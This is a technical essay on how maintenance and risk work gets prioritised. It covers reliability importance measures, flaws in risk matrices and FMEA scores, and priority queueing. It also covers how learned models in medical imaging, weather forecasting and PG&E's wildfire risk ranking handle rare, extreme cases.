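Suppose a protective device is needed 0.1 times a year on average and fails 1 time in 100,000 when needed. Each failure causes an accident, and the whole system averages 0.0001 accidents a year. The device's failures account for 0.1 × 0.00001, or 0.000001 accidents a year, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 1%. If the device were certain to fail, the system would average about 0.1 accidents a year, so its risk achievement worth is about 1,000.

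Making this device perfect would remove only 1% of the risk, so a planner looking for improvements would be right to leave it alone. But that figure doesn't measure how much the risk would rise if the device failed, which matters when deciding whether to defer its maintenance. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) drew this distinction when they defined the measures in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. They recommended risk achievement worth for maintenance and risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth carries the same information as Fussell-Vesely importance.

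Allocating maintenance by Fussell-Vesely importance can also take it away from the parts it has kept reliable. When a part contributes little of the total risk, the measure is nearly proportional to X, so good maintenance lowers the part's score. The parts that past maintenance has kept reliable therefore get the lowest scores, as asthma patients did in the pneumonia data.

Risk achievement worth instead overstates the effect of a deferral, because one late test does not make a device certain to fail. The system's risk rises by only 3% if the delay quadruples X, and doubles if years of neglect raise X to 1 in 1,000. To judge a deferral, the planner needs *a* multiplied by the likely increase in X. The quantity *a* is called Birnbaum importance, and Laitonen and Niemelä prefer to use it with the failure probability instead of the other two measures.

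They show how a relative measure can mislead. In their example, adding a second pump and valve cuts a system's failure probability from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 47,000. This raises the Fussell-Vesely importance of the shared pipe from 0.1% to 47%, although the pipe is no more likely to fail than before.

The US nuclear industry's draft guidance, NEI 00-04, uses both measures. It makes a part a candidate for the safety-significant class if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.5%, its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or a shared failure of several similar parts has a risk achievement worth above 20. Meeting one criterion is enough, so a part that rarely fails can still qualify. If the device in the example were ten times as reliable, its Fussell-Vesely importance would drop to 0.1%, and it would qualify only through its risk achievement worth.

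In a worked example from the guidance, the failure of one valve raises risk by a factor of 1.7, which is below the limit, but the failure of three similar valves together raises it by a factor of 54. A planner who considers one overhaul at a time might defer all three. ACRS's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the US nuclear regulator's safety advisers, warned about such groups. The advisers also said that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that gaps in the risk model distort every score. According to *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025), the usual measures can miss a part that hardly changes how often accidents happen but delays the failure of the reactor's containment.

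### Risk matrices and multiplied scores

A risk matrix needs no such model, which helps explain its popularity. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, reports more than 100 papers on the use of matrices in oil and gas. The three researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

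*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs share a rating, and others have ratings that cover overlapping ranges of risk. In an example from the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, the top category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss gets the same score as a $50 billion oil-well blowout.

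Cox also showed that a risk matrix meeting three conditions must colour its whole lowest-probability row green, however severe the consequences. The conditions are that every hazard in a red cell has a higher expected risk than every hazard in a green one, that a small increase in probability and severity does not take a hazard straight from green to red, and that cells with similar extreme risks share a colour. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theorem and gives an informal argument for it.

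The reason is that the lowest row includes probabilities down to zero. Even its most severe cell contains hazards with almost no expected risk, so that cell cannot be red, and the other conditions rule out an intermediate colour. People may reasonably worry about the rare, severe events in that cell, but colouring it red breaks the consistency rule. Adding more rows at low probabilities helps, because the bottom row then covers only extremely unlikely events.

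Risk matrices do not always give rare events a low priority. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox about two oil leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small leak would rate medium and the large one high, although the small leak loses more oil overall, about 52 pounds a week.

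Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. A maintenance backlog may well have this pattern, with many frequent small failures and a few rare large ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix measures probability and severity from 0 to 1, divides each at 0.5, and is used on hazards whose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with both values below 0.5 rates low, but its expected risk is above 0.125. A hazard with either value above 0.5 rates medium, but its expected risk is below 0.125. The matrix therefore puts every pair of low and medium hazards in the wrong order. Real hazards will not fit this pattern so exactly, and in this example the error ranks rare, severe events too high.

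Multiplied scores have related problems. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers often score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply them. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" because it treats ranks as if they were quantities, leaves gaps in the scale and gives the same product to very different failures. For example, a failure with a severity of 10 and other scores of 1 and 10 gets 100, as does one with a severity of 4 and two other scores of 5. No product falls between 900 and the maximum of 1,000.

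The scale engineers use to score probability can reverse a ranking. On NASA's scale, a tenfold rise in the score represents a 500-fold rise in probability. The pump seal from the earlier example scores 10 for probability and perhaps 3 for severity on that scale, while the relief valve scores 1 and 10. Multiplying the scores ranks the seal above the valve, 30 to 10, even though the valve had the higher expected risk based on the near-miss records. A learned model that estimates probabilities avoids these flaws unless someone sorts its output into bands or trains it to reproduce the old scores.

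### How a low rank becomes a long wait

How long a low-ranked job waits depends heavily on how busy the crews are. Alan Cobham's *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954) derives the average waits and describes how a waiting unit "may move back owing to the arrival of units holding higher priorities". Low-ranked jobs in a maintenance backlog can be deferred in the same way without anyone noticing.

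Take one crew and two classes of job. The crew always chooses a high-priority job if there is one, but finishes whatever it has started. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the shares of the crew's time that high- and low-priority work take up, and let R be the average time left on the current job when a new one arrives. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the waits from what stands ahead of each job. A new high-priority job waits for the current job and for the high-priority jobs already in line, which take ρ₁W₁ on average. So W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, or

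W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁).

A low-priority job waits for the current job and for everything already in line. It also waits for every high-priority job that arrives in the meantime, which adds ρ₁W₂. Solving for its wait gives

W₂ = R/[(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)].

Suppose job times follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few long ones) with an average of one day. If high-priority work takes 85% of the crew's time and low-priority work takes 10%, then R is 0.95 days, and high-priority jobs wait about 6 days on average while low-priority jobs wait about 127. Adding roughly one high-priority job a month raises the 85% to 88%, and the average waits become about 8 and 408 days.

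If the repair on circuit B is assigned to the low class, each day of waiting adds $274 of expected loss. A 6-day wait adds about $1,700, a 127-day wait about $35,000 and, with no change in the circuit itself, a 408-day wait about $112,000.

Larger workforces have shorter waits, but low-priority jobs still wait much longer than high-priority ones. Cobham's paper also covers several crews working from one list. With ten crews and ten times the work, high-priority jobs would wait about half a day and low-priority jobs 11 days, still a ratio of 20 to 1. The same small rise in high-priority work would lengthen the low-priority wait to 39 days. All these waits are long-run averages for jobs that arrive at random, and when crews are this close to full capacity, actual waits can take years to approach those averages.

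The formula stops working when jobs arrive faster than the crew can do them, as Cobham acknowledged in a correction (*Priority Assignment*, 1955). If high-priority work took up 92% of capacity in the one-crew example, the total load would be 102%. High-priority jobs would still wait only about 12 days, but the low-priority backlog would grow by about seven jobs a year without limit. A real operator would probably pay for overtime or contractors eventually, if someone was watching the low-priority backlog.

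Crews can also sort jobs by length. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* applies Cobham's results to a repair shop that does the shortest jobs first. This order keeps the average wait down, so it will appeal to any department that managers judge by the number of jobs closed. But it makes a long overhaul of a protective device wait behind shorter jobs, regardless of risk.

### Letting priority grow with age

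One remedy is to let a job's priority rise while it waits. In a scheme that Leonard Kleinrock introduced, each job's priority is its waiting time multiplied by a rate for its class. High-priority jobs gain faster, but an old low-priority job eventually overtakes a new high-priority one. Haviv and Ravner (2015), in *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue*, give Kleinrock's formula for the waits. For two classes, let *r* be the low rate divided by the high rate, and let F be the wait if the crew simply took jobs in order of arrival, which is R/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂). Then

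W₂ = F/[1 − ρ₁(1 − r)] and W₁ = F − ρ₂(1 − r)W₂.

For the one-crew example, the average waits in days are:

| Rule | High-priority jobs, 85% load | Low-priority jobs, 85% load | High-priority jobs, 88% load | Low-priority jobs, 88% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 6 | 127 | 8 | 408 |
| High-priority jobs gain 10 times as fast | 12 | 81 | 28 | 236 |
| High-priority jobs gain twice as fast | 17 | 33 | 45 | 88 |
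| Order of arrival | 19 | 19 | 49 | 49 |

At the lower load, moving from strict priority to the 10-to-1 rule takes 46 days off each low-priority wait and adds about 5 days to each high-priority one. Because there are 8.5 times as many high-priority jobs, the total waiting time stays the same. Virtamo proves this result in general. Changing the order of jobs adds no crew time, so shortening one class's wait lengthens another's.

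Ageing therefore reduces the expected loss only if the average low-priority job carries more risk per day than the average high-priority one, or if risk grows as jobs wait. A roughly correct ranking rules out the first condition. Growing risk is plausible for hidden failures, because the second year without a valve test is more dangerous than the first. Ageing also limits how long a wrong score can delay a job, whereas strict priority sets no limit.

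Ageing, which raises a job's priority as it waits, delays urgent work, most of all when crews are overloaded. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, compared ageing with strict priority for hospitals near or beyond capacity. Under strict priority, only the lowest class faced ever-longer waits, provided there was capacity for the others. Under ageing with fixed rates, every class did. They suggest keeping ageing for the upper classes and leaving the lowest class under strict priority. That makes sense if the patients in the lowest class really are the least urgent, but in a maintenance backlog it would leave a relief valve whose risk had been scored too low at the back of the queue.

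*High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) examines a rule under which low-priority jobs start to gain priority only after a set delay. Waits fall between those under strict priority and those under immediate ageing. A planner could let minor repairs sit for six months before they began to compete with urgent ones. An overdue valve test would move up the list, but no faster than a faded warning sign of the same class and age.

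## Controlled experiments: how learned models treat rare and extreme cases

Queueing theory shows how long a low score can delay a job, but not how often a learned model gives a dangerous job a low score. To measure that, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Medical imaging and weather forecasting supply some of the clearest cases because both fields keep large records of what happened. Some models in these fields did badly on rare cases despite excellent average results, while others correctly predicted events more extreme than any on record at the same place.

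### Good averages that hide a dangerous minority

An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up on x-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays to detect 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

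The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or undrained, so the team could score the two groups separately. The team did similar checks on networks for hip fractures and for abnormal bones and joints. The table gives some results as AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

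| Task and measure | All cases | Group (share of cases) | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, AUC | 0.87 | With a drain (80%) | 0.94 |
| | | Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 |
| Hip fracture, share found | 98.1% | Cervical fractures (13%) | 91.1% |
| | | Subtle fractures (6%) | 90.0% |
| Abnormal bone or joint, AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware (11%) | 0.98 |
| | | Degenerative joint disease (43%) | 0.76 |

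The overall AUC for collapsed lungs mostly reflected the treated cases, and the network did worst on the patients in most danger. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so this result applies to priority lists more directly than most. A maintenance model could come to rely on signs of past repairs in the same way. If crews usually fit a clamp to a leaking pipe and the model learns from inspection photographs, a clamp could raise a pipe's score, and unclamped leaks would rank too low. The study covered only x-rays, so applying its result to maintenance is an inference.

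By these figures, the hip network missed about 12 of 643 fractures. About seven of the 12 were cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone and made up only an eighth of all the fractures. Rarity probably contributed but can't be the whole explanation. Metal hardware was rare, and the network found it easily because a steel plate is easy to see. Joint disease was four times as common as hardware and gave the worst result in that test. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of such images as abnormal.

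A model may score a rare fault well if the fault has an obvious sign. It is less likely to do so for a stuck relief valve, because the valve looks normal from outside.

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors do not always match the information developers have about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard check, breaking results down by recorded categories, cannot find a weakness tied to something that nobody recorded. If a maintenance log doesn't distinguish stuck valves from leaking ones, the same check would also miss a weakness specific to one of them.

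### A weather model that never saw a major hurricane

In the x-ray tests the dangerous cases were few or hard to see, but weather researchers have removed them from the training data altogether. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a neural network called FourCastNet on global weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. A control version lost a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms.

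The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The full and control versions forecast the storms fairly well, though they usually made them somewhat too weak, but the version trained without strong storms did not forecast them well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, while every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. It was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, and its output contained no sign that the storm forecasts were wrong.

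If a maintenance model halves every asset's risk, the priority order stays the same, but if it compresses the highest risks, the worst assets no longer stand out from merely bad ones. FourCastNet made the second kind of error when it predicted Category 5 storms as moderate Category 3 ones. A plant whose records contain many leaks but no ruptures is in a similar position to the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms. The comparison is loose, though, because FourCastNet predicts how the atmosphere changes from one six-hour step to the next, while a maintenance model usually works from a few facts about each asset.

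Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet without the strong storms from just one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These did much better in that ocean than the version trained without strong storms from any ocean. For three of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, one of them roughly matched the version trained on all the data. FourCastNet had evidently learned about strong storms in one ocean from those in another. It did not learn about them from storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, which work by different physics.

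A model can also forecast an event more extreme than any in its local training data by learning from similar events elsewhere. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain around Dubai in 12 hours. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, had forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm. To see why, they trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 mm, leaving Dubai's own records unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the storm then fell to just over 30 mm, while its global accuracy on 72 test dates hardly changed.

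So GraphCast had relied on heavier storms in other places rather than extrapolating from Dubai's lighter ones. But it underpredicted five storms elsewhere that had at least 90 mm of rain. Its forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The researchers attribute part of that error to smoothing, since neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than small areas of intense rain.

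The Dubai result supports the hope that a model trained on valves from many plants would recognise a danger new to one of them, if another plant has had the same failure and recorded it in the same terms. It does not support that hope for failures that no plant in the industry has had.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues controlled what their models learned from, while other researchers have tested finished models on extremes that occurred later. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not for the rare storms that turn suddenly. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran a much larger comparison, with 162,751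 heat records from 2020 alone, counted by place and time. In ordinary conditions, most of the AI models had smaller errors than a leading physics-based model. But the physics-based model was better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

Two replies in October 2026 disputed what this means. Each AI model in the comparison issues a single forecast, and training it to minimize squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow will reach either 36°C or 44°C with equal chance. The best forecast by squared error is 40°C, so even the best forecast will be four degrees too low if the temperature reaches 44°C and breaks a record. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting observed extremes can distort a comparison, so they also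 tested the occasions when the forecast itself exceeded the old record. The physics-based model still performed better.

The replies used *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts from one starting point. The share of forecasts that predict an event serves as its probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of that year's heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, against 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles.

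The AI ensembles were also better *calibrated*, meaning their predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as one AI ensemble predicted three days ahead, and 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. This is good evidence that learned models don't necessarily underestimate the probability of unprecedented events.

Calibration is also the right test of a maintenance score after an accident. If a model correctly gives each of 1,000 towers a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in a given year, on average one tower a year will collapse despite its low score. The collapse alone doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

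*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year and found similar results for heat and cold, but mixed results for wind. For two-day forecasts of heat far beyond the old local record, an AI ensemble called WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics-based ensemble on a measure that counts both missed extremes and false alarms. But in the 28 cases where such heat occurred, its forecasts were 18% worse. Its overall gain came from giving less probability to extreme heat that never occurred.

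Twenty-eight cases is a small sample, and some may belong to the same heatwave. For extreme cold, all four AI ensembles did improve on the events that happened. The choice of reference also matters. The physics-based ensemble predicted extreme heat about eight times too often in this test, but Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted heat records too rarely. The two teams used different thresholds and checked the forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather.

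Even so, the heat result matters to anyone choosing a maintenance model by its overall score. A new model can score better than the old one by assigning lower failure probabilities to sound equipment, while doing worse on the few items that fail. False alarms take up crew time, so the improvement is real, but it doesn't help predict rare failures like the relief valve's.

A forecast can also locate an extreme event correctly but misjudge its severity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI ensemble predicted a cyclone's position better than the physics-based one for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a model trained on both a dedicated cyclone database and general weather data predicted intensity better than specialised models did,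 so the weakness is not permanent. The equivalent in maintenance would be a model that correctly identifies the pipe most likely to burst but underestimates the damage, which would lower the pipe's place on a list ranked by expected risk.

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report another favourable result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained a storm-generating model on ten years of rainfall in southeast Texas, after withholding the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the early rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate extreme continuations, without providing the real storm's duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

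The model succeeded beyond its training data, but the researchers had to request an extreme storm. They say that planners should treat generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record. A similar model could help a utility imagine how bad a failure might be, but it would be much less useful for estimating how likely the failure is, which is the number planners usually lack.

### Trial and error when disasters are rare

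Some learned schedulers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its choices according to the costs that follow. Circuit B from the earlier example has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a $200 million fire. If a scheduler trains on 1,000 simulated years, there is a 61% chance that no fire occurs, in which case it will learn that the repair prevents nothing. If one fire occurs, it will estimate the loss at $200,000 a year, twice the true figure. It would need about 100 fires, or 200,000 simulated years, to bring its typical error down to 10%.

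Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, noted that ordinary methods are likely to learn slowly when important events occur at their natural rate. They proposed making the events more common in the simulator and giving each one less weight. If the simulator starts fires on circuit B in 1 year out of 20 and counts each at a hundredth of its cost, 1,000 simulated years will contain about 50 fires, and the typical error falls to about 14%. Frank and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge and tested them on randomly generated decision problems.

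The weight of one hundredth is the true probability divided by the simulated one, so calculating it requires knowing the true probability. If the estimate of that probability is wrong by a factor of five, so is the learned value of the repair. The rare events also happened regardless of what the program did, whereas maintenance is supposed to change how often failures happen. *FIRE* (2022) extended the approach to a program that keeps changing its decisions as it learns. Its task was choosing when to back up computing services and move them between servers that occasionally fail, which is closer to maintenance but still fairly different.

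Reinforcement learning can also estimate rare-event quantities accurately from far less data than direct counting needs, even when the wait for the event grows exponentially with the number of states. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves this for temporal difference learning, which estimates the value of each state from the estimated values of the states that follow it.

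The idea resembles the earlier calculation from near misses. Suppose a disaster takes five steps in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the next, so that 1 attempt in 100,000 ends in disaster. In 5,000 complete attempts there would probably be no disaster. But 1,000 observations of each step, also 5,000 in total, would be enough to estimate the chance of disaster to within about 20%. This requires data on every step, including the late ones that seldom occur in a well-run plant.

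The evidence on maintenance itself is much less direct. Miller and Dubrawski noted in 2019 that most academic work on predictive maintenance focused on forecasting condition and failure, with less on scheduling. The scheduler that van Staden and colleagues built for service contracts aimed to reduce average cost, so its 5% saving doesn't show how it handles rare disasters. Baranowski and Bauer's 2026 simulation reported bad outcomes separately, but those were the worst 10% of scenarios, which are far more common than a failure expected once in thousands of years.

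"Rare" can also mean something milder. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass, 2026) uses 27 simulated refrigerators, 17 to train a shared model and 10 to test it. Failures are rare in this dataset in the sense that few sensor readings come shortly before one. The model predicts only whether any failure will occur within a set period, so it too groups minor faults with dangerous ones.

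### Language models and work orders

An operator could also have a language model rate a job's urgency from the text of its work order. None of the experiments above tested whether a language model would rank rare critical jobs correctly. The weather results are also hard to apply here, because a language model learns from an enormous range of text, not just one company's failure log.

That breadth might help, because a language model has probably been trained on accident reports about stuck relief valves and could give weight to a failure that the plant has never had, much as GraphCast used storms from elsewhere. But "annual valve test overdue" sounds less urgent than "pump leaking badly, operators complaining", and a model that relied on tone would wrongly rank the pump first. Both possibilities are guesses. A useful test would take work orders whose priority experienced engineers had already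 agreed on, include enough rare critical jobs to score them separately, and describe some of those jobs in the flat wording that real inspectors use.

### From a prediction to a repair

In the x-ray and weather experiments, researchers could check predictions against what was actually true, which maintenance researchers can seldom do. A radiologist could relabel the images, and the forecasts did not affect the weather. In maintenance, the crews' work has already affected which failures appear in the log. Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers set the true probabilities, but for the same reason they cannot show whether those probabilities resemble a real plant's.

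Nearly all these experiments also evaluate only the models' predictions. Vanderschueren and colleagues did turn predictions into service schedules and costs, but not for rare failures. The harm from a low score also depends on deadlines and on how busy the crews are. To measure that harm, researchers would have to follow real jobs from the day a model scored them until someone did the work or the equipment failed.

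## Wildfire risk models: what happens to the ranking when extremes are left out

California's wildfire models are the best documented case of learned risk ranking in everyday use. State regulators require power companies to explain their methods, outside groups can obtain the data, and consultants have reviewed several versions. None of these records tracks a repair from its score to its completion, but they show how a calculation meant to prevent the largest fires can leave them out.

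### From outages to a ranked list

PG&E's ranking starts with 23 outage models, described in its *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024). Fourteen cover equipment such as fuses and transformers, and nine cover things that hit the lines, such as branches, squirrels and balloons. The company trains them on events from fire seasons since 2015. It includes damage that inspectors found after deliberate power shutoffs, but leaves out existing defects found in other inspections because modellers need an exact time to match each event with the weather. Many near misses are therefore missing from the training data. PG&E also tried using open repair tags as a predictor for capacitor banks, fuses and reclosers but dropped them, so an overdue repair on one of these does not by itself raise the estimated chance of failure.

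The model for the next step, from outage to ignition, uses data on 134,241 outages and 5,061 ignitions. Some kinds of equipment had so few ignitions that the modellers had to pool their data. In tests, the highest-scoring quarter of outages included about 80% of the ignitions. That is a good result for ignitions in general, but most of them presumably stayed small. Mitchell (2023), in *Analysis of Utility Wildfire Risk Assessments and Mitigations in California*, points out that utilities have not shown the same skill at predicting where catastrophic, wind-driven fires start.

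To estimate consequence, PG&E divides its territory into 100-metre squares. For a fire starting in each square, it predicts the acres burned, buildings damaged and people killed, and combines the three into one value. Version 4 also adjusts for how easily residents could escape and firefighters could put the fire out.

PG&E multiplies probability by consequence for each asset or map square, adds up the results along each circuit segment, and divides by the miles of overhead line. It then ranks the segments by risk per mile. The company's planners asked for this measure, which stops a segment from ranking high just because it is long. But averaging can lower a segment's rank even when one stretch is dangerous. If one mile of a ten-mile segment has a risk of 100 and the other nine have a risk of 1 each, the segment averages 10.9 and ranks below one with a risk of 12 on every mile. PG&E keeps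 the scores for individual assets, so planners can still find the dangerous mile by checking them.

### How maintenance and safety settings affect the data

Capacitor banks, which adjust the voltage on long lines, start more fires per failure than any other equipment PG&E models, about 13 fires from 45 failures in a season. Yet PG&E's model of their failures has a reported AUC of only 0.52, barely better than guessing. The company's specialists noted that crews inspect the banks every year and have no backlog of repairs on them. The modellers suspect that this maintenance makes the remaining failures harder to predict. The model may still be right about the average bank, so capacitor banks as a group need not rank too low, but planners can't use it to identify the banks most likely to fail.

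PG&E did correct for one kind of prevention. In 2021 it introduced fast-trip settings, which make protective devices cut the power more readily when they detect a fault. The settings cause more outages but fewer fires, so a model trained on the raw records could mistake a protected circuit for a safe one. For 2021 and 2022, PG&E therefore calculated

corrected count = recorded count/(1 + f × α),

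where *f* is the share of the season's days with the settings on and α is the fractional change in events that they cause. If the settings were on for 40% of days and halved ignitions, 10 recorded ignitions would become 12.5.

That formula spreads ignitions evenly over the season, but PG&E turns the settings on when the danger is high. If those 40% of days would have had 70% of the ignitions, the corrected count should be about 15.4. PG&E says the overall effect on version 4 is minor because only two of the eight seasons needed correcting, but it expects the effect to matter more as new seasons are added.

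### How much the first learned version changed

PG&E hired the consultancy E3 to review an earlier version of the model. In *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model*, Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues (2021) judged the model suitable for its narrow purpose of deciding where to focus work. Its training data contained only about 460 ignitions. When PG&E tested it on ignitions from 2019, it achieved an AUC of 0.74 for fires involving conductors and 0.64 for fires involving vegetation, while the previous model did no better than guessing. The reviewers warned that AUC measures performance across the whole ranking, whereas PG&E would probably treat only the top few percent of risk first.

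The reviewers did not validate the fire simulations, although consequence scores had a relatively large effect on the results. They also asked PG&E for a list showing how the new model had changed its choice of work, but the company could not provide one. At that stage the model added little to what PG&E's experts already knew, and the experts made the final choices, which probably limited the harm a bad score could do. By the time it reviewed version 4, E3 was recommending that the models play a larger role in decisions as they improved, which makes errors in the ranking more important.

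### Why the largest fires are hard to include

Wildfire losses are *fat-tailed*: a few enormous events account for most of the total. *Tail Risk and Event Statistics for Utility Planning* (Mitchell, 2023) explains how this affects risk models. Joseph Mitchell, a consultant, wrote the draft white paper, dated July 12, 2023, at the request of safety staff at the California Public Utilities Commission. He wrote it on behalf of the Mussey Grade Road Alliance of Ramona, which regularly participates in utility cases.

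Mitchell argues that fire sizes follow a *power law*, meaning that the number of fires larger than *x* is proportional to x^(−α). For fires that California power lines started between 2005 and 2019, α is about 0.44, although that value comes from a line drawn as a guide to the eye, not a formal fit. When α is below 1, the average fire size depends on the largest possible fire, and without an upper limit the average is infinite.

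The arithmetic is simple if α is 0.5. For fires between a smallest size *m* and a largest size *L*, the probability density is proportional to x^(−3/2), and

average size = (√L − √m)/(1/√m − 1/√L) = √(mL).

If *m* is 100 acres and *L* is 500,000, the average is about 7,100 acres. The 5% of fires that exceed 25,000 acres burn 79% of the total area. If a simulator stopped every fire at 25,000 acres, the average would fall to about 2,750.

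The utilities' simulations also left out extremes. Technosylva, the software company that supplies all three large utilities, simulated only the first eight hours of each fire. According to Mitchell, the simulated fires rarely grew beyond about 25,000 acres in PG&E's data or 50,000 in Southern California Edison's, while real fires in the worst conditions sometimes exceed 200,000. Edison studied 174 past fires and found that much of their growth came after the first eight hours.

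Stopping a simulation early saves computing time and limits the errors in wind and vegetation that build up as the fire spreads. The software also leaves out firefighting, which matters more as a fire approaches a town. PG&E nevertheless extended its limit from eight hours to 24 in version 4.

It is less certain that losses follow a power law than that large fires matter. Mitchell reports that PG&E could not show in its 2021 analysis that a power law described extreme losses significantly better than the lognormal distribution it had been using. The lognormal often fitted the whole dataset slightly better but gave too little weight to the biggest losses. PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) adopted power-law distributions for their company-wide risk estimates, but not for ranking individual circuits. SDG&E reported that the change raised its estimate of total wildfire risk by 15%, far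 less than the hypothetical calculation might suggest.

Adding more hours does not change the underlying equations, which were developed from fires in weak winds. According to the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), the simulators use the Rothermel equations, which researchers developed from laboratory fires in winds below 12 miles per hour, equivalent to about 30 miles per hour in the field. Gusts in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 came close to 100 miles per hour. The equations also don't explicitly include burning embers, which the wind can carry far ahead of a fire. Modellers can add a separate ember calculation, but the original methods for doing so were designed for flat or regularly rolling ground.

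Planners also simulate weather from past days. PG&E uses 571 of the worst days from 2003 to 2022, and San Diego uses 125 from 2013 to 2021. Edison uses between 29 and 464 days for each climate zone, drawn from 1980 to 2021. Using real days ensures that the wind, temperature and dryness can occur together. But none of these periods includes January 2025, and past days leave out realistic combinations that haven't happened yet.

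### When wind both breaks the line and spreads the fire

As in the relief valve example, multiplying two averages can understate the risk when they are related. If *P* is the chance of an ignition on a given day and *C* is the damage it would cause,

average(P × C) = average(P) × average(C) + covariance(P, C).

The last term is positive when the same weather raises both. High wind, for example, knocks branches and wires together, then drives the fire through dry vegetation. Mitchell analysed outage data from San Diego and found that the outage rate rose tenfold with every 15 to 20 mile-per-hour increase in gust speed.

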